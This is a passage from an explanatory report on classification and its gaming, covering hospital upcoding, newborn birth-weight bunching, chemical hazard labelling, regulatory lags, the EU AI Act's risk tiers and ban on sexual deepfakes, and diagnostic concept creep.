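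Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different*, studied a diagnosis that gives coders a lot of discretion. Doctors often find it hard to tell simple pneumonia from certain other respiratory infections, but hospitals received about $2,000 more for treating the other infections. The table shows how much the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose between 1989 and 1996.

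| Hospital ownership | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Not-for-profit throughout | 10 |
| For-profit throughout | 23 |
| Converted to for-profit | 37 |

A change of ownership is unlikely to have made patients' lungs so much worse. Converted hospitals may have differed in other ways, such as being short of money, but the share also dropped significantly after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity made upcoding risky. Ownership wasn't decisive, since not-for-profit hospitals in areas dominated by for-profit ones upcoded almost as much as their competitors.

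### Newborns just below the line

The clearest measurement of gaming comes from German neonatal wards. Until 2003 they received a daily rate for each baby. Since then payment has depended partly on birth weight, with eight thresholds between 600 and 2,500 grams. *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) gives the average payments, as of 2010, for babies who survived. Four of the nine weight classes are enough to show how large the jumps are.

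| Birth weight | Average payment | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,249 g | €34,075 | 45.2 days |
| 1,250–1,499 g | €27,205 | 36.6 days |
| 1,500–1,999 g | €13,848 | 12.3 days |
| 2,000–2,499 g | €4,080 | 5.1 days |

A hospital is paid about €13,400 more for a baby recorded at 1,490 grams than for one recorded at 1,510 grams, although the two need almost the same care. This jump in payment is a notch like those in Pakistan's income tax.

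Economists test for gaming at a notch by looking for bunching, an unnatural pile-up of cases on the profitable side. Birth weights should follow a smooth curve, with nearly as many babies just below 1,500 grams as just above. In 2008 German hospitals recorded 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams and only 65 between 1,500 and 1,519. An even split would have put about 404 in each band, so around 340 babies, or 84% of those who belonged in the upper band, seem to have been recorded in the lower one. The estimate is rough because some of these babies probably weighed more than 1,519 grams.

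For a better estimate, Jürges and Köberlein fitted a smooth curve to the number of births at each weight. The curve drew on births over a wide enough range to even out both the pile-up below each line and the gap above it, and so approximated how many births there would have been at each weight without the payment rule. They then subtracted the predicted number from the recorded number in a narrow band below the line:

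upcoded babies = recorded births − predicted births

The estimated number of upcoded babies depends somewhat on the width of the band. For 2003 to 2010, the estimate is about 7,000 with a 10-gram band, 11,758 with a 20-gram band and 12,133 with a 30-gram band. It hardly grows after 20 grams, so most of the upcoded babies were within 20 grams below a threshold. Using the 30-gram band, Jürges and Köberlein estimate the excess payments at €114 million. The yearly number of upcoded babies rose from 562 in 2003, when only some hospitals had joined the new system, to 2,012 in 2010.

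A pile-up doesn't prove gaming by itself. Scales became more precise over these years and staff rounded less. Since a weight rounded to 1,500 grams counts as above the line, less rounding would also move babies below it. Several comparisons make this an inadequate explanation:

- At 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 grams, where payment does not change, the share of babies recorded just below the round number stayed at about 40% throughout.
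- The shift towards lower weights remained after Jürges and Köberlein removed every baby recorded at exactly a threshold weight.
- Stillborn babies bring no payment for neonatal care, and the new system had no visible effect on their recorded weights.
- Upcoding was concentrated in counties with specialised centres, which are the hospitals that receive the higher payments.

Real changes in weight are an even less likely explanation. A doctor could in principle deliver a baby early to keep its weight below a threshold, but prenatal ultrasound estimates are often off by 10%, or 150 grams for a baby of this size, which is too imprecise to target a difference of 20 grams.

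Some of the bunching is older than the payment rule. Hospitals were already recording too many babies just below 1,000 and 1,500 grams in the 1990s, perhaps because they reported their results by weight class and looked better with a few heavier babies in the lower class. Staff also have to know where a threshold is to game it, and the 875-gram threshold, which is hard to remember, accounts for only 114 of the 12,133 cases.

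Doctors and midwives recorded the weights, and they more often shifted babies born earlier in pregnancy, who tend to stay longer and cost more. They less often shifted babies in critical condition, for whom the hospital receives a flat €3,037 if the baby dies within the first few days. Jürges and Köberlein think staff find it easier to falsify a weight when they can tell themselves that the payment will then match the cost. This excuse is partly valid, because the fee for a 1,510-gram baby is based on the average baby in a class that extends to 1,999 grams, so the hospital probably loses money on the smallest ones. But shifting the baby below the line overcorrects, because the hospital then gets the fee for a class of much smaller babies.

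The lower recorded weight does not seem to have changed the baby's treatment. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann studied all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found no difference in the quantity or quality of care for babies recorded below a payment threshold.

### Risk scores in private Medicare plans

The largest sums are in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of eligible Medicare patients. The government pays these plans more for members with higher risk scores, which depend on recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, most doctors' payments don't depend on diagnoses, so doctors have less reason to record every one.

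In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) measured how a county's average risk score changed as the share of people in private plans changed. Comparing the two groups directly would not work, because the people who join private plans may differ in health from those who don't. Suppose everyone in a county would score 1.00 in traditional Medicare and 1.10 in a private plan. If the private share rises from 20% to 30%, the county's average score rises from 1.02 to 1.03, though nobody has become sicker. If both recorded patients' conditions in the same way, moving people between them would leave the average unchanged. From such changes, Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans produced risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The method assumes that health in a county doesn't happen to worsen just as private plans expand.

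The most-cited current estimate comes from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. It projects that scores in private plans will be about 10% higher in 2026 than for similar people in traditional Medicare. By law, the government must cut all the plans' scores by at least 5.9%, and it has never cut them by more. That leaves them about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.035), at a cost of $22 billion. The gap before the cut was about 14% in 2024, and MedPAC attributes much of the decline to a new formula for calculating the scores.

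The uniform cut affects plans very unequally. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, so those plans lost more from the cut than they gained from the extra coding. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional level and kept most of the gain.

Insurers dispute the size of the gap. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that put the gap at only 1.5–2%. MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the commission's work at an insurers' event in September (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*). Even by the lower estimate, private plans record more than traditional Medicare does, and *The Game(ing) isn't Over* (Correa and Patil) says that few people contest the direction of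 the gap.

### How much of the rise is fuller recording?

Nobody knows how much of the extra coding by private plans is fraud. MedPAC lists both more complete documentation and fraudulent diagnoses among the causes and says the available data are often not enough to separate them. Hospital coding has the same problem. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue* reports that hospitals upcoded an additional 27% of all discharges for heart failure and shock in 2019 compared with 2011, but the researchers behind the figure could not say how much of the increase was fraud and how much was better recording.

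Some of it was surely better recording. Medicare expected this when it introduced diagnosis groups, because hospitals had kept poor track of conditions that developed after admission, and it lowered its rates in advance to compensate (*Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs*, The Fiscal Times). Recording also takes time and money. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin found that after a payment reform in 2007, hospitals with electronic records increased their use of top codes more than those without electronic records. That fits the idea that computers made complete recording quicker and cheaper, though they would do the same for dishonest recording.

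More complete recording explains some of the studies better than others. It could explain much of Dafny's result, since hospitals had little reason to note complications in patients over 69 until 1988. It fits the pneumonia result less well, because lawsuits should not stop hospitals from recording a diagnosis accurately, although hospitals afraid of being sued might stop anyway. It can't explain the newborn result, because recording a 1,510-gram baby as 1,490 grams makes the record less accurate without making it more complete.

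### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

No evidence from chemical labelling is as precise as the birth-weight study. The best-known case concerns till receipts. The printer heats the paper, and a chemical in the coating turns it dark. For years that chemical was usually bisphenol A, which can interfere with hormones.

Bisphenol S does the same job as bisphenol A and has the same two phenol rings, joined through a sulphur atom instead of a carbon atom. The EU put both substances in the same hazard category, for chemicals presumed to damage human reproduction, but added bisphenol S several years later.

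| Step in the EU | Bisphenol A | Bisphenol S |
|---|---|---|
| Expert committee recommends the category | 2014 | 2020 |
| Commission adopts the harmonised classification | 2016 | 2022 |
| Classification applies | March 2018 | Late 2023 |

In December 2016 the EU also restricted bisphenol A in thermal paper to less than 0.02% by weight from January 2020. This was in effect a ban, because the paper needs much more than that to work. In 2020 the European Chemicals Agency, which had been surveying paper makers, reported that bisphenol S had replaced bisphenol A in thermal paper.

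More than a year before the EU adopted the restriction, Rochester and Bolden's *Bisphenol S and F* (2015), a review of 32 laboratory and animal studies, concluded that bisphenol S was about as hormonally active as bisphenol A. The authorities were worried enough about the switch to have the agency monitor it.

The paper makers obeyed the law, which required them to stop using bisphenol A but did not specify a replacement. Bisphenol S had no harmonised classification at the time, and a firm could argue that it had picked the available substitute that worked. But the switch probably did little or nothing to reduce the risk to people such as cashiers, who handle receipts all day. That makes it boundary gaming in effect, whatever the firms intended, although their intent would matter for a fine.

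The mistake was to treat unclassified substances as safer. A substance can lack a classification because tests found little wrong with it or because the authorities have not yet assessed it, and the label doesn't show which. Similarly, lawmakers considered some of the AI uses missing from Annex III harmless and probably never considered others.

### Just under a concentration limit

Most chemical products are mixtures, and a mixture generally takes on an ingredient's hazard category only when that ingredient reaches a certain concentration. For substances in the category that now includes both bisphenols, the general EU limit is 0.3%. Some ingredients have stricter limits. A paint that contains the preservative methylisothiazolinone, a common cause of skin allergy, has to carry an allergy warning at concentrations of 0.0015% or more.

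Suppose one manufacturer cuts a reproductive toxicant in a cleaning fluid from 3% to 0.2%, and another cuts it from 0.31% to 0.29%. Both mixtures leave the category. The first contains 93% less of the substance, which is what lawmakers would want, while the second contains about 6% less and is practically the same product. The replacement ingredient matters too, since either firm could use a similar substance that nobody has classified yet.

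Many substitutions are real improvements. When a glue maker replaces hexane with heptane, which damages nerves much less, its product also moves to a lower category, and its workers are better off. The number of products that leave a category is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless somebody also checks how much the risk fell.

Researchers could look for bunching in mixtures as they did with babies, but they would need exact concentrations from many firms. Safety data sheets often give only a range, and recipes are trade secrets.

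### Why gaming would be harder to see in AI

When a hospital upcodes a patient, the insurer that pays the bill has a reason to check the coding and a file to check it against. A hiring tool that stays out of the high-risk tier produces no comparable bill, and the applicants harmed may never learn that a tool was involved. Higher hospital codes can innocently reflect more thorough staff, whereas an AI vendor in too low a tier may simply not have looked at the rules. Some developers do want the stricter category, for example in Germany, where the scheme for reimbursing health apps covers only those that count as medical devices.

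What an inspector can check afterwards also matters. Jürges and Köberlein point out that it is almost impossible to prove that a single birth weight is false, because newborns lose around 10% of their weight in the first few days. The gaming became visible only in the totals. Individual diagnoses are easier to check. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *DRG 89* (1989) reported an error rate of 16.5% for one of the main pneumonia codes. According to Pifer Parduhn's *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (2026), federal auditors said this September that two private plans had received almost $180 million too much over two years by exaggerating how ill their members were.

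| What decides the category | Checking one case afterwards | Finding gaming in the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Birth weight | Almost impossible | Yes, from bunching |
| Diagnosis | Possible, unless the medical record itself is false | Yes, after a price change or by comparing insurers |
| Concentration in a mixture | Possible with a laboratory test | Only with exact recipes from many firms |
| Stated purpose of an AI system | The documents can be read, but real use needs logs or access to customers | No suitable measure yet |

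A stated purpose is the hardest of these to check for gaming. An inspector can catch contradictions between a vendor's manual and its advertising, but a consistent description may still be a pretext. Purposes also have no natural order, so there is no smooth distribution in which a suspicious cluster would stand out.

Some of the checks from the newborn study might still work on AI products. Stillborn babies served as a comparison group because the payment rule gave nobody a reason to change their recorded weights. Products sold only where no law with risk categories applies could serve as a similar comparison. If a vendor's American brochure offers to "rank candidates" and its European one offers to "organise applications", but the software is identical, the wording has probably changed because of the law. If the European version lacks the ranking feature, the law has changed the product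 itself.

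## How long does it take to move something into another category?

Moving something into another category usually takes years, and sometimes decades. EU authorities need more than five years to settle the official hazard class of a typical chemical. American hospitals began using the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to code diagnoses 25 years after the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed it. The AI Act has a procedure for adding uses to the high-risk tier, but the European Commission does not appear to have used it yet. The EU can move faster. In 2026 it banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people, and the ban began to apply about 11 months after the scandal that prompted it.

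### From evidence to use

Moving something into another category usually involves six stages. Evidence builds up that it is in the wrong category, and someone entitled to do so proposes a change. Experts give an opinion, an authority adopts a legal act, and the act later takes effect. People then have to start using the new category, which can take longer than the first five stages combined.

The later stages, from the expert committee's recommendation to the date the new category became binding on suppliers, took about four years for bisphenol A and about three for bisphenol S.

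Published figures for the lag seldom cover all six stages, so two figures for the same system can differ by a decade and both be correct.

### Waiting for the next edition

The DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder from its first edition. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study in which experienced clinicians read the personality tests of 30 gay and 30 straight men and could not tell the groups apart. The American Psychiatric Association's board removed the diagnosis in December 1973, after several years of protests at the association's meetings. Opponents forced a referendum the next year, and 58% of the members who voted upheld the decision.

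The lag was about 16 years if we count from Hooker's 1957 study, but one small study would not have convinced most psychiatrists at the time. Evidence alone also can't always settle how to classify something. Psychiatrists had to decide what a disorder is, and the association came to emphasise distress and impaired functioning, which many gay people did not have.

The ICD took another 16 years to remove homosexuality. Its ninth revision, which the WHO approved in the mid-1970s, still listed it, and the WHO's member states didn't endorse the next full revision, ICD-10, until May 1990. When a list changes mainly in whole editions, each missed revision means a long wait. Disagreement was also an obstacle, since some countries still opposed the American decision. ICD-10 kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their sexual orientation, and only ICD-11 dropped it.

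A new edition can take years to come into use after it is endorsed. The United States switched to ICD-10 for death certificates in 1999 but for clinical coding only in October 2015. Clinical coding took longer mostly because hospitals and insurers had to rebuild their billing around the new diagnosis codes, whereas no payments depend on the codes on death certificates. The government first proposed a deadline of 2011, then set it for 2013 and later moved it to 2014, before Congress delayed it again. Each extension helped unprepared hospitals but wasted some of the money that others had spent preparing.

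WHO member states adopted ICD-11 in May 2019 and it took effect in January 2022, but by early 2025 the WHO counted only 14 countries that had begun to collect or report data with it. The United States still uses its own version of ICD-10.

Adding something new can be much quicker. The WHO issued an emergency code for Covid-19 within weeks of the first reports, and American hospitals were using it by April 2020. The WHO had kept some codes free for this purpose, and nobody had much reason to object because the new code did not take patients, money or legal duties away from an existing category.

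### Five years for a chemical, then more for the controls

*The Need for Speed* (Santos, Buonsante and colleagues, 2022) reports how long each step of EU chemical regulation took for 1,109 substances that had entered the system since 2007. Harmonised classification, which binds every supplier, took a median of over five and a half years. Restricting a dangerous use then took another five years, and phasing a substance out under the authorisation process took another nine. By contrast, a company can register a new chemical and start selling it within about three weeks.

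The European Environmental Bureau, a network of 180 campaign groups that wants faster controls, published the study. The data come from the European Chemicals Agency's own files, so the individual durations are fairly credible, but the headline totals deserve more caution. Santos and colleagues say harmonised classification takes 19 years and five months "from start to finish". They get this figure by adding the typical times for evaluation, for deciding which kind of regulation is needed, and for the classification itself. The five and a half years is more reliable, because not every chemical goes through each step, the steps can overlap, and the sum of several medians is not the median for the whole process.

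They also praise how quickly officials can add a substance to the list of "substances of very high concern", which commits the EU in principle to phasing it out. This takes around six months. But many substances qualify because they already have a harmonised classification as a carcinogen or reproductive toxicant, and the six months doesn't include the slower process of getting that classification.

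An official figure exists for one later stage, when companies must apply for permission to keep using a substance after its phase-out date. The Commission has three months to draft a decision once two expert committees have given their opinions. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* reports that it took 14.5 months on average, and that some procedures took as long as 54 months. These are delays in granting or refusing permits, so they can't be used to estimate how long a classification takes, although the same Commission departments and much of the same expertise are involved.

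The Commission told the European Ombudsman that three months was unrealistic. Two of its departments share the work and have to agree. Applications arrived in large batches, companies left out information, and officials put all pending files on hold while waiting for two court judgments. The Ombudsman accepted that the files were complex but rejected this as an excuse for missing a legal deadline, and found maladministration.

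A company that applies in time may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, so it can benefit more from a thin application that leads to months of questions than from a complete one. The Ombudsman's staff inspected 12 files and worried that some applicants might be exploiting this, though they did not show that any had done so deliberately.

### How a new use joins the high-risk list

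Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add, change or remove uses in Annex III by delegated act, which is a shorter route than passing a full new law. According to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce people's protection overall.

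If researchers found that software for screening tenants wrongly rejects thousands of people, the Commission could probably add tenant screening by itself, because renting a home is arguably an essential private service, which is one of the eight areas. If the trouble came from chatbots sold as companions for lonely people, Parliament and the Council would have to pass an amending law to create a new area, since none of the eight obviously covers companionship. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the first official report on whether new areas are necessary isn't due until August 2028, and further reports are due every four years after that.

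The same article requires the Commission to review the list of uses and the list of banned practices once a year. If the evidence on tenant screening came out just after one review and officials waited for the next, the delay would be 12 months. Drafting and consultation might take six more months, though the Act sets no limit. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The total would be 21 to 24 months, or as little as nine if the Commission started at once. Providers would presumably also get some time to comply.

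The Commission sent its first review on 20 May 2026, although "once a year" can naturally be read as requiring a report by August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It had consulted the member states on the two lists in May and June 2025. Many saw no need to amend Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They considered a change premature because the high-risk rules did not apply yet and the guidelines on them had not been published. One country suggested a ban on AI systems for making or spreading malware. The Commission thought other EU laws probably covered the risk and set the proposal aside for monitoring.

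The member states' answer made sense, since it is hard to judge a list that no one has had to apply. But when the report came out, much of its evidence about their views was nearly a year old, a long time in this field. Most of the governments consulted had also seen no need for new prohibitions, yet the EU adopted one within two months of the report.

### The rules that arrived late

That prohibition was part of Regulation 2026/1744, whose main purpose was to postpone the high-risk rules. It delayed the rules for Annex III systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, by 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products by a year. The new dates did not move any system to another tier. The delay came between adopting a category and applying it, as with ICD-10 in American hospitals.

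The main reason was missing technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the matching parts of the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what, say, adequate data quality means. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. The European Parliament's research service reports that the bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. Many countries were also late in setting up enforcement authorities, and the classification guidelines were late too.

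In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Annex III rules start six months after it confirmed that standards and other help were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the rules can't start earlier even if the standards are ready, and providers may still have to comply before they are.

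Sources give different dates for the adoption of the postponement. The research service's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but the text in the Official Journal records the European Parliament's vote on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The original deadline was 2 August, so a firm that waited for legal certainty before it stopped preparing could stop only six days before that deadline.

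In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want stricter rules could make nearly the same complaint, because applicants go another 16 months without the protection of the high-risk duties.

### A ban in eleven months

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in underwear. Users could request the edits in public replies, so the pictures spread immediately and the women often saw them. Governments in several countries protested, the company restricted the feature, and in late January the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms.

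The AI Act did not specifically ban such a system. The Commission's bill to postpone the high-risk rules, which was already before Parliament and the Council, did not ban it either, but the two institutions added a ban during negotiations in the spring. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March and replaced them on 16 June with the text it had agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). The June vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, but it covered the entire law, including the postponement, so it does not measure support for the ban alone.

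The AI Act ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person made without their explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

A provider cannot avoid the ban by describing its product as a general image editor. The European Parliament and Council banned the sale of any system intended to make the forbidden images. They also banned the sale of a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and responding to reports of misuse. So a tool for designing adverts could fall under the ban if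 ordinary prompts reliably make it undress a person in a photograph and its provider has done little to prevent this. A business that uses the same tool only for adverts does not break the ban, because a deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden images.

### Why this change was fast

Under the formal rules, the ban should have taken longer than an ordinary change to the high-risk tier, because the Commission can change the high-risk list in Annex III by delegated act, but only a new law can change the list of prohibited practices.

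The biggest advantage was probably that a bill was already in progress. The Commission had published it in November 2025, and everyone involved needed to finish before the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August, so an amendment added to it had the same deadline. A separate proposal to ban the same systems would have needed its own impact assessment, negotiations and place on the agenda. The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to publication.

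Anyone could also see what Grok had done, whereas bias in tenant screening shows up only in statistics, which experts can dispute for years. The ban needed little preparation because it mostly specifies what providers must not sell and leaves them to choose the safeguards. High-risk duties require standards, documentation and in some cases outside assessors. Political will helped too, since few companies want to publicly defend tools that undress people in images, although many will argue about the exact boundaries of the recruitment software category.

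The EU took eleven months to react to this scandal, but the problem was older. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude, which altered photographs of women to make them look naked, drew worldwide attention. Its maker withdrew it within days, but similar apps soon replaced it. Counting from June 2019, the lag was nearly seven and a half years, longer than the median for classifying a chemical. Such apps had existed for five years when legislators completed the original AI Act in 2024, but the Act did not ban them.

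The quick route will therefore be available only occasionally. A harm that causes a scandal while a suitable bill is open may get a rule within the year, but one that builds up slowly, or becomes public a month after the bill closes, will probably have to wait.

### Systems already on the market

Even after the high-risk rules take effect, Article 111(2) exempts existing high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly. The cutoff date for this exemption moved with the start date of the rules. The Commission's draft guidelines used 2 August 2026, but the amended article refers to the date when the high-risk rules apply, which for Annex III systems appears to be 2 December 2027.

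The European Parliament and Council also clarified that the exemption applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same version to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption expires only for systems meant for public authorities.

This gives vendors a reason to release products before the cutoff and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even when a redesign would make them safer. The incentive should be fairly weak for general assistants, because their makers can hardly stop improving them, and replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change in design. It is stronger for a narrow scoring tool that a company can leave untouched for years, so the exemption may last longest for the oldest software.

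The same law treats other existing systems more strictly. The ban on sexual images applies to both old and new systems. Makers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 got only four extra months to mark their output as artificial. Marking output and blocking forbidden images may be easier than documenting how a system was trained years ago. That is a reasonable argument for some exemption, but not obviously for one without an end date.

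### The lags compared with new models

The table shows where each clock starts and stops, because the durations cover different stages.

| Change | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality leaves the DSM | Hooker's study, 1957 | Board's decision, December 1973 | About 16 years |
| Homosexuality leaves the ICD | DSM decision, December 1973 | ICD-10 endorsed, May 1990 | 16 years 5 months |
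| ICD-10 in US clinical coding | Endorsed, May 1990 | In use, October 2015 | 25 years 4 months |
| ICD-11 | Adopted, May 2019 | In effect, January 2022 | 2 years 7 months |
| Harmonised classification of a chemical (median) | Start of the procedure | End of the procedure | Over 5½ years |
| Later controls on a chemical (typical) | Hazard identified | Restriction or phase-out | 5 or 9 more years |
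| Draft decision on permission to use a chemical (average) | Expert opinions | Commission's draft | 14.5 months |
| Annex III high-risk rules | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Due to apply, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Standards for high-risk AI | Request, May 2023 | First standard, October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | ChatGPT released, November 2022 | In effect, August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
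| Ban on sexual images of real people | Grok scandal, January 2026 | In effect, December 2026 | 11 months |

AI developers work on a much shorter cycle. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and versions 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5 by the end of September 2025, about one every five months, and the industry has not slowed down since. At that pace, a developer would release two new versions between a scandal and a ban as quick as the one on sexual images, and three during the 16-month postponement. A delegated act that took 21 to 24 months would come four or five versions after the evidence for it, or about 14 versions after if AI categories took as long to revise as chemical ones.

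These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the problem. Annex III lists uses, and ranking job applicants is the same use whichever model does it, so most releases give no reason to change the list. A release matters for the tiers when it makes a new use practical or an old one much more common. The rules for general-purpose models are the best example. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, which were still open when ChatGPT came out. The legislators were lucky with their timing here too, because if ChatGPT had come out in late 2024, they would have had to amend a finished law.

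The comparison raises more concern about the evidence than about the list itself. A good study of how an assistant treats job applicants may take a year to run and publish. By then the assistant's developer has probably replaced the model and can say, sometimes correctly, that the new one doesn't have the fault the study found. Bisphenol A, by contrast, is still the same molecule even if toxicologists take five years to study it.

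### The case for going slowly

There are good reasons not to revise categories every few months. A provider of hiring software needs to know its duties long before it designs a product, and a small firm that has paid for an assessment will be angry if its product leaves the tier a year later. Stable categories also make records comparable over time. When a country changes its disease codes, statisticians have to work out whether a rise in some illness is real or caused by the new definitions.

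Early evidence can also be wrong, or too weak to survive a lawsuit. The EU's courts annulled the classification of titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen years after the Commission adopted it. They also annulled two Commission decisions that allowed companies to use dangerous substances, because the Commission had not properly weighed the uncertainty about the risk in one case and the evidence of safer alternatives in the other. A rushed decision that a court later annuls may be worse than a slow one, since firms and the public have to adjust twice.

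When experts spend time checking studies, the answer becomes more reliable. The benefit is less clear when a finished opinion waits for two departments to agree. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission's internal guidelines told staff to follow the expert committees in most cases, which leaves little justification for disagreements that last months or years. The Ombudsman also argued that the Commission should reject an application when there is serious doubt about it, rather than keep the file open while the company goes on using the substance.

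Waiting for better evidence has another weakness under the AI Act, since the EU has postponed the rules that would produce that evidence. Member states had already declined to revise Annex III because they had no experience of applying it. The Commission must report in August 2028 on whether the list needs new areas, when the high-risk rules for Annex III will have applied for only eight months. Systems sold before the cutoff and left unchanged will still be exempt, so officials will know least about the products that have been in use the longest.

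## Do categories widen over time?

Some categories widen over time, but not as a general rule. When researchers applied successive editions of the DSM to the same patients, about as many people on average qualified for a diagnosis under the newer edition as under the older one, despite psychiatry's reputation for turning ordinary unhappiness into illness. Elsewhere in medicine, lowering a single threshold has given tens of millions of people a new label. Changes to the AI Act in 2026 both widened and narrowed its categories.

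### Why a count can rise

Suppose the number of people in a town with a certain diagnosis doubles in ten years. The definition may have widened, so that doctors now require four symptoms instead of five. Doctors may have found more of the people who would have qualified all along, perhaps because a clinic opened. Or the condition itself may have become more common. Only a wider definition is category creep, but all three could produce the same yearly totals.

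Researchers can isolate the effect of the definition by having the same doctors apply the old and new versions to the same patients at the same time. Any difference must then come from the wording. To learn whether the condition has become more common, they would have to examine random samples of the town's residents in both years using the same definition.

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems will raise the same problem. The number of entries could double because lawmakers added uses to Annex III, because inspectors caught providers who had failed to register, or because more employers started using AI in hiring.

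### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam makes the best-known argument that categories widen. He argues that psychology's concepts of harm have expanded "vertically" to include milder cases and "horizontally" to include new kinds of case. His examples are abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice.

*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021) describes how the meaning of "bullying" widened. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Its meaning later expanded horizontally to include adults at work, online abuse and leaving people out, and vertically to include acts that happen only once or are unintentional.

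One proposed cause is that people in rich countries have become more sensitive to harm, and another is that severe harm has become rarer, so the concept expands to include milder harm. Laboratory experiments give the second idea some support. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue. As blue dots became less common, people began to count other dots as blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals, so it could plausibly happen to an inspector who sees fewer and fewer blatant violations.

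Once people count severe neglect as abuse, they can more easily recognise it and act on it. But a wider concept may also make serious cases seem more trivial and lead people to overreact to minor ones.

*Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder* (Haslam, 2016) applies the argument to the DSM. The manual grew from 106 diagnoses in 1952 to more than 300 by 2000, but this is weak evidence that categories widened, because some of the growth came from splitting old ones. The second edition, for example, divided a single diagnosis of "sexual deviation" into eight. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* reports that the psychiatrists Zimmerman and Spitzer attribute the increase almost entirely to finer distinctions of this kind.

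Haslam has better evidence than the count. The second edition of the DSM added tics and many childhood problems, the third added extreme shyness, and the fifth added gambling as an addiction. Some thresholds also fell. In 1980 a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder required an event "outside the range of usual human experience", but later editions accepted less direct experiences, such as seeing someone else get seriously hurt. The fifth edition also dropped a rule against diagnosing depression in people bereaved in the previous two months.

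### The same patients under two editions

Examples like these can't show whether widening is typical, because someone could probably find examples of tightening too. Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, therefore collected 123 studies that each diagnosed the same people under two consecutive editions at the same time. The studies yielded 476 results, which allowed 123 comparisons for specific disorders.

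For each comparison, Fabiano and Haslam divided the rate of diagnosis under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one. If 10% of a group qualified under the old criteria and 15% under the new ones, the relative rate would be 1.5. A relative rate below 1 means the criteria tightened. They give the averages in *Is psychiatry shrinking what's considered normal*, their article in The Conversation explaining the study.

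| Revision | Average relative rate |
|---|---|
| DSM-III (1980) to DSM-III-R (1987) | 1.11 |
| DSM-III-R to DSM-IV (1994) | 0.95 |
| DSM-IV to DSM-5 (2013) | 1.01 |
| All revisions | 1.0 |

The ratio did not differ reliably from 1 for any of the three revisions. Some individual diagnoses loosened, including autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in 1987, and generalised anxiety disorder and several eating disorders in 2013. A similar number tightened, including autism in 2013.

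The result for autism is surprising because Haslam had earlier used the 2013 definition as an example of widening, since it absorbed Asperger's syndrome. Both descriptions can be right, because the name "autism" now covers more kinds of patient, while the stricter criteria probably exclude some people who would previously have had one of the separate diagnoses.

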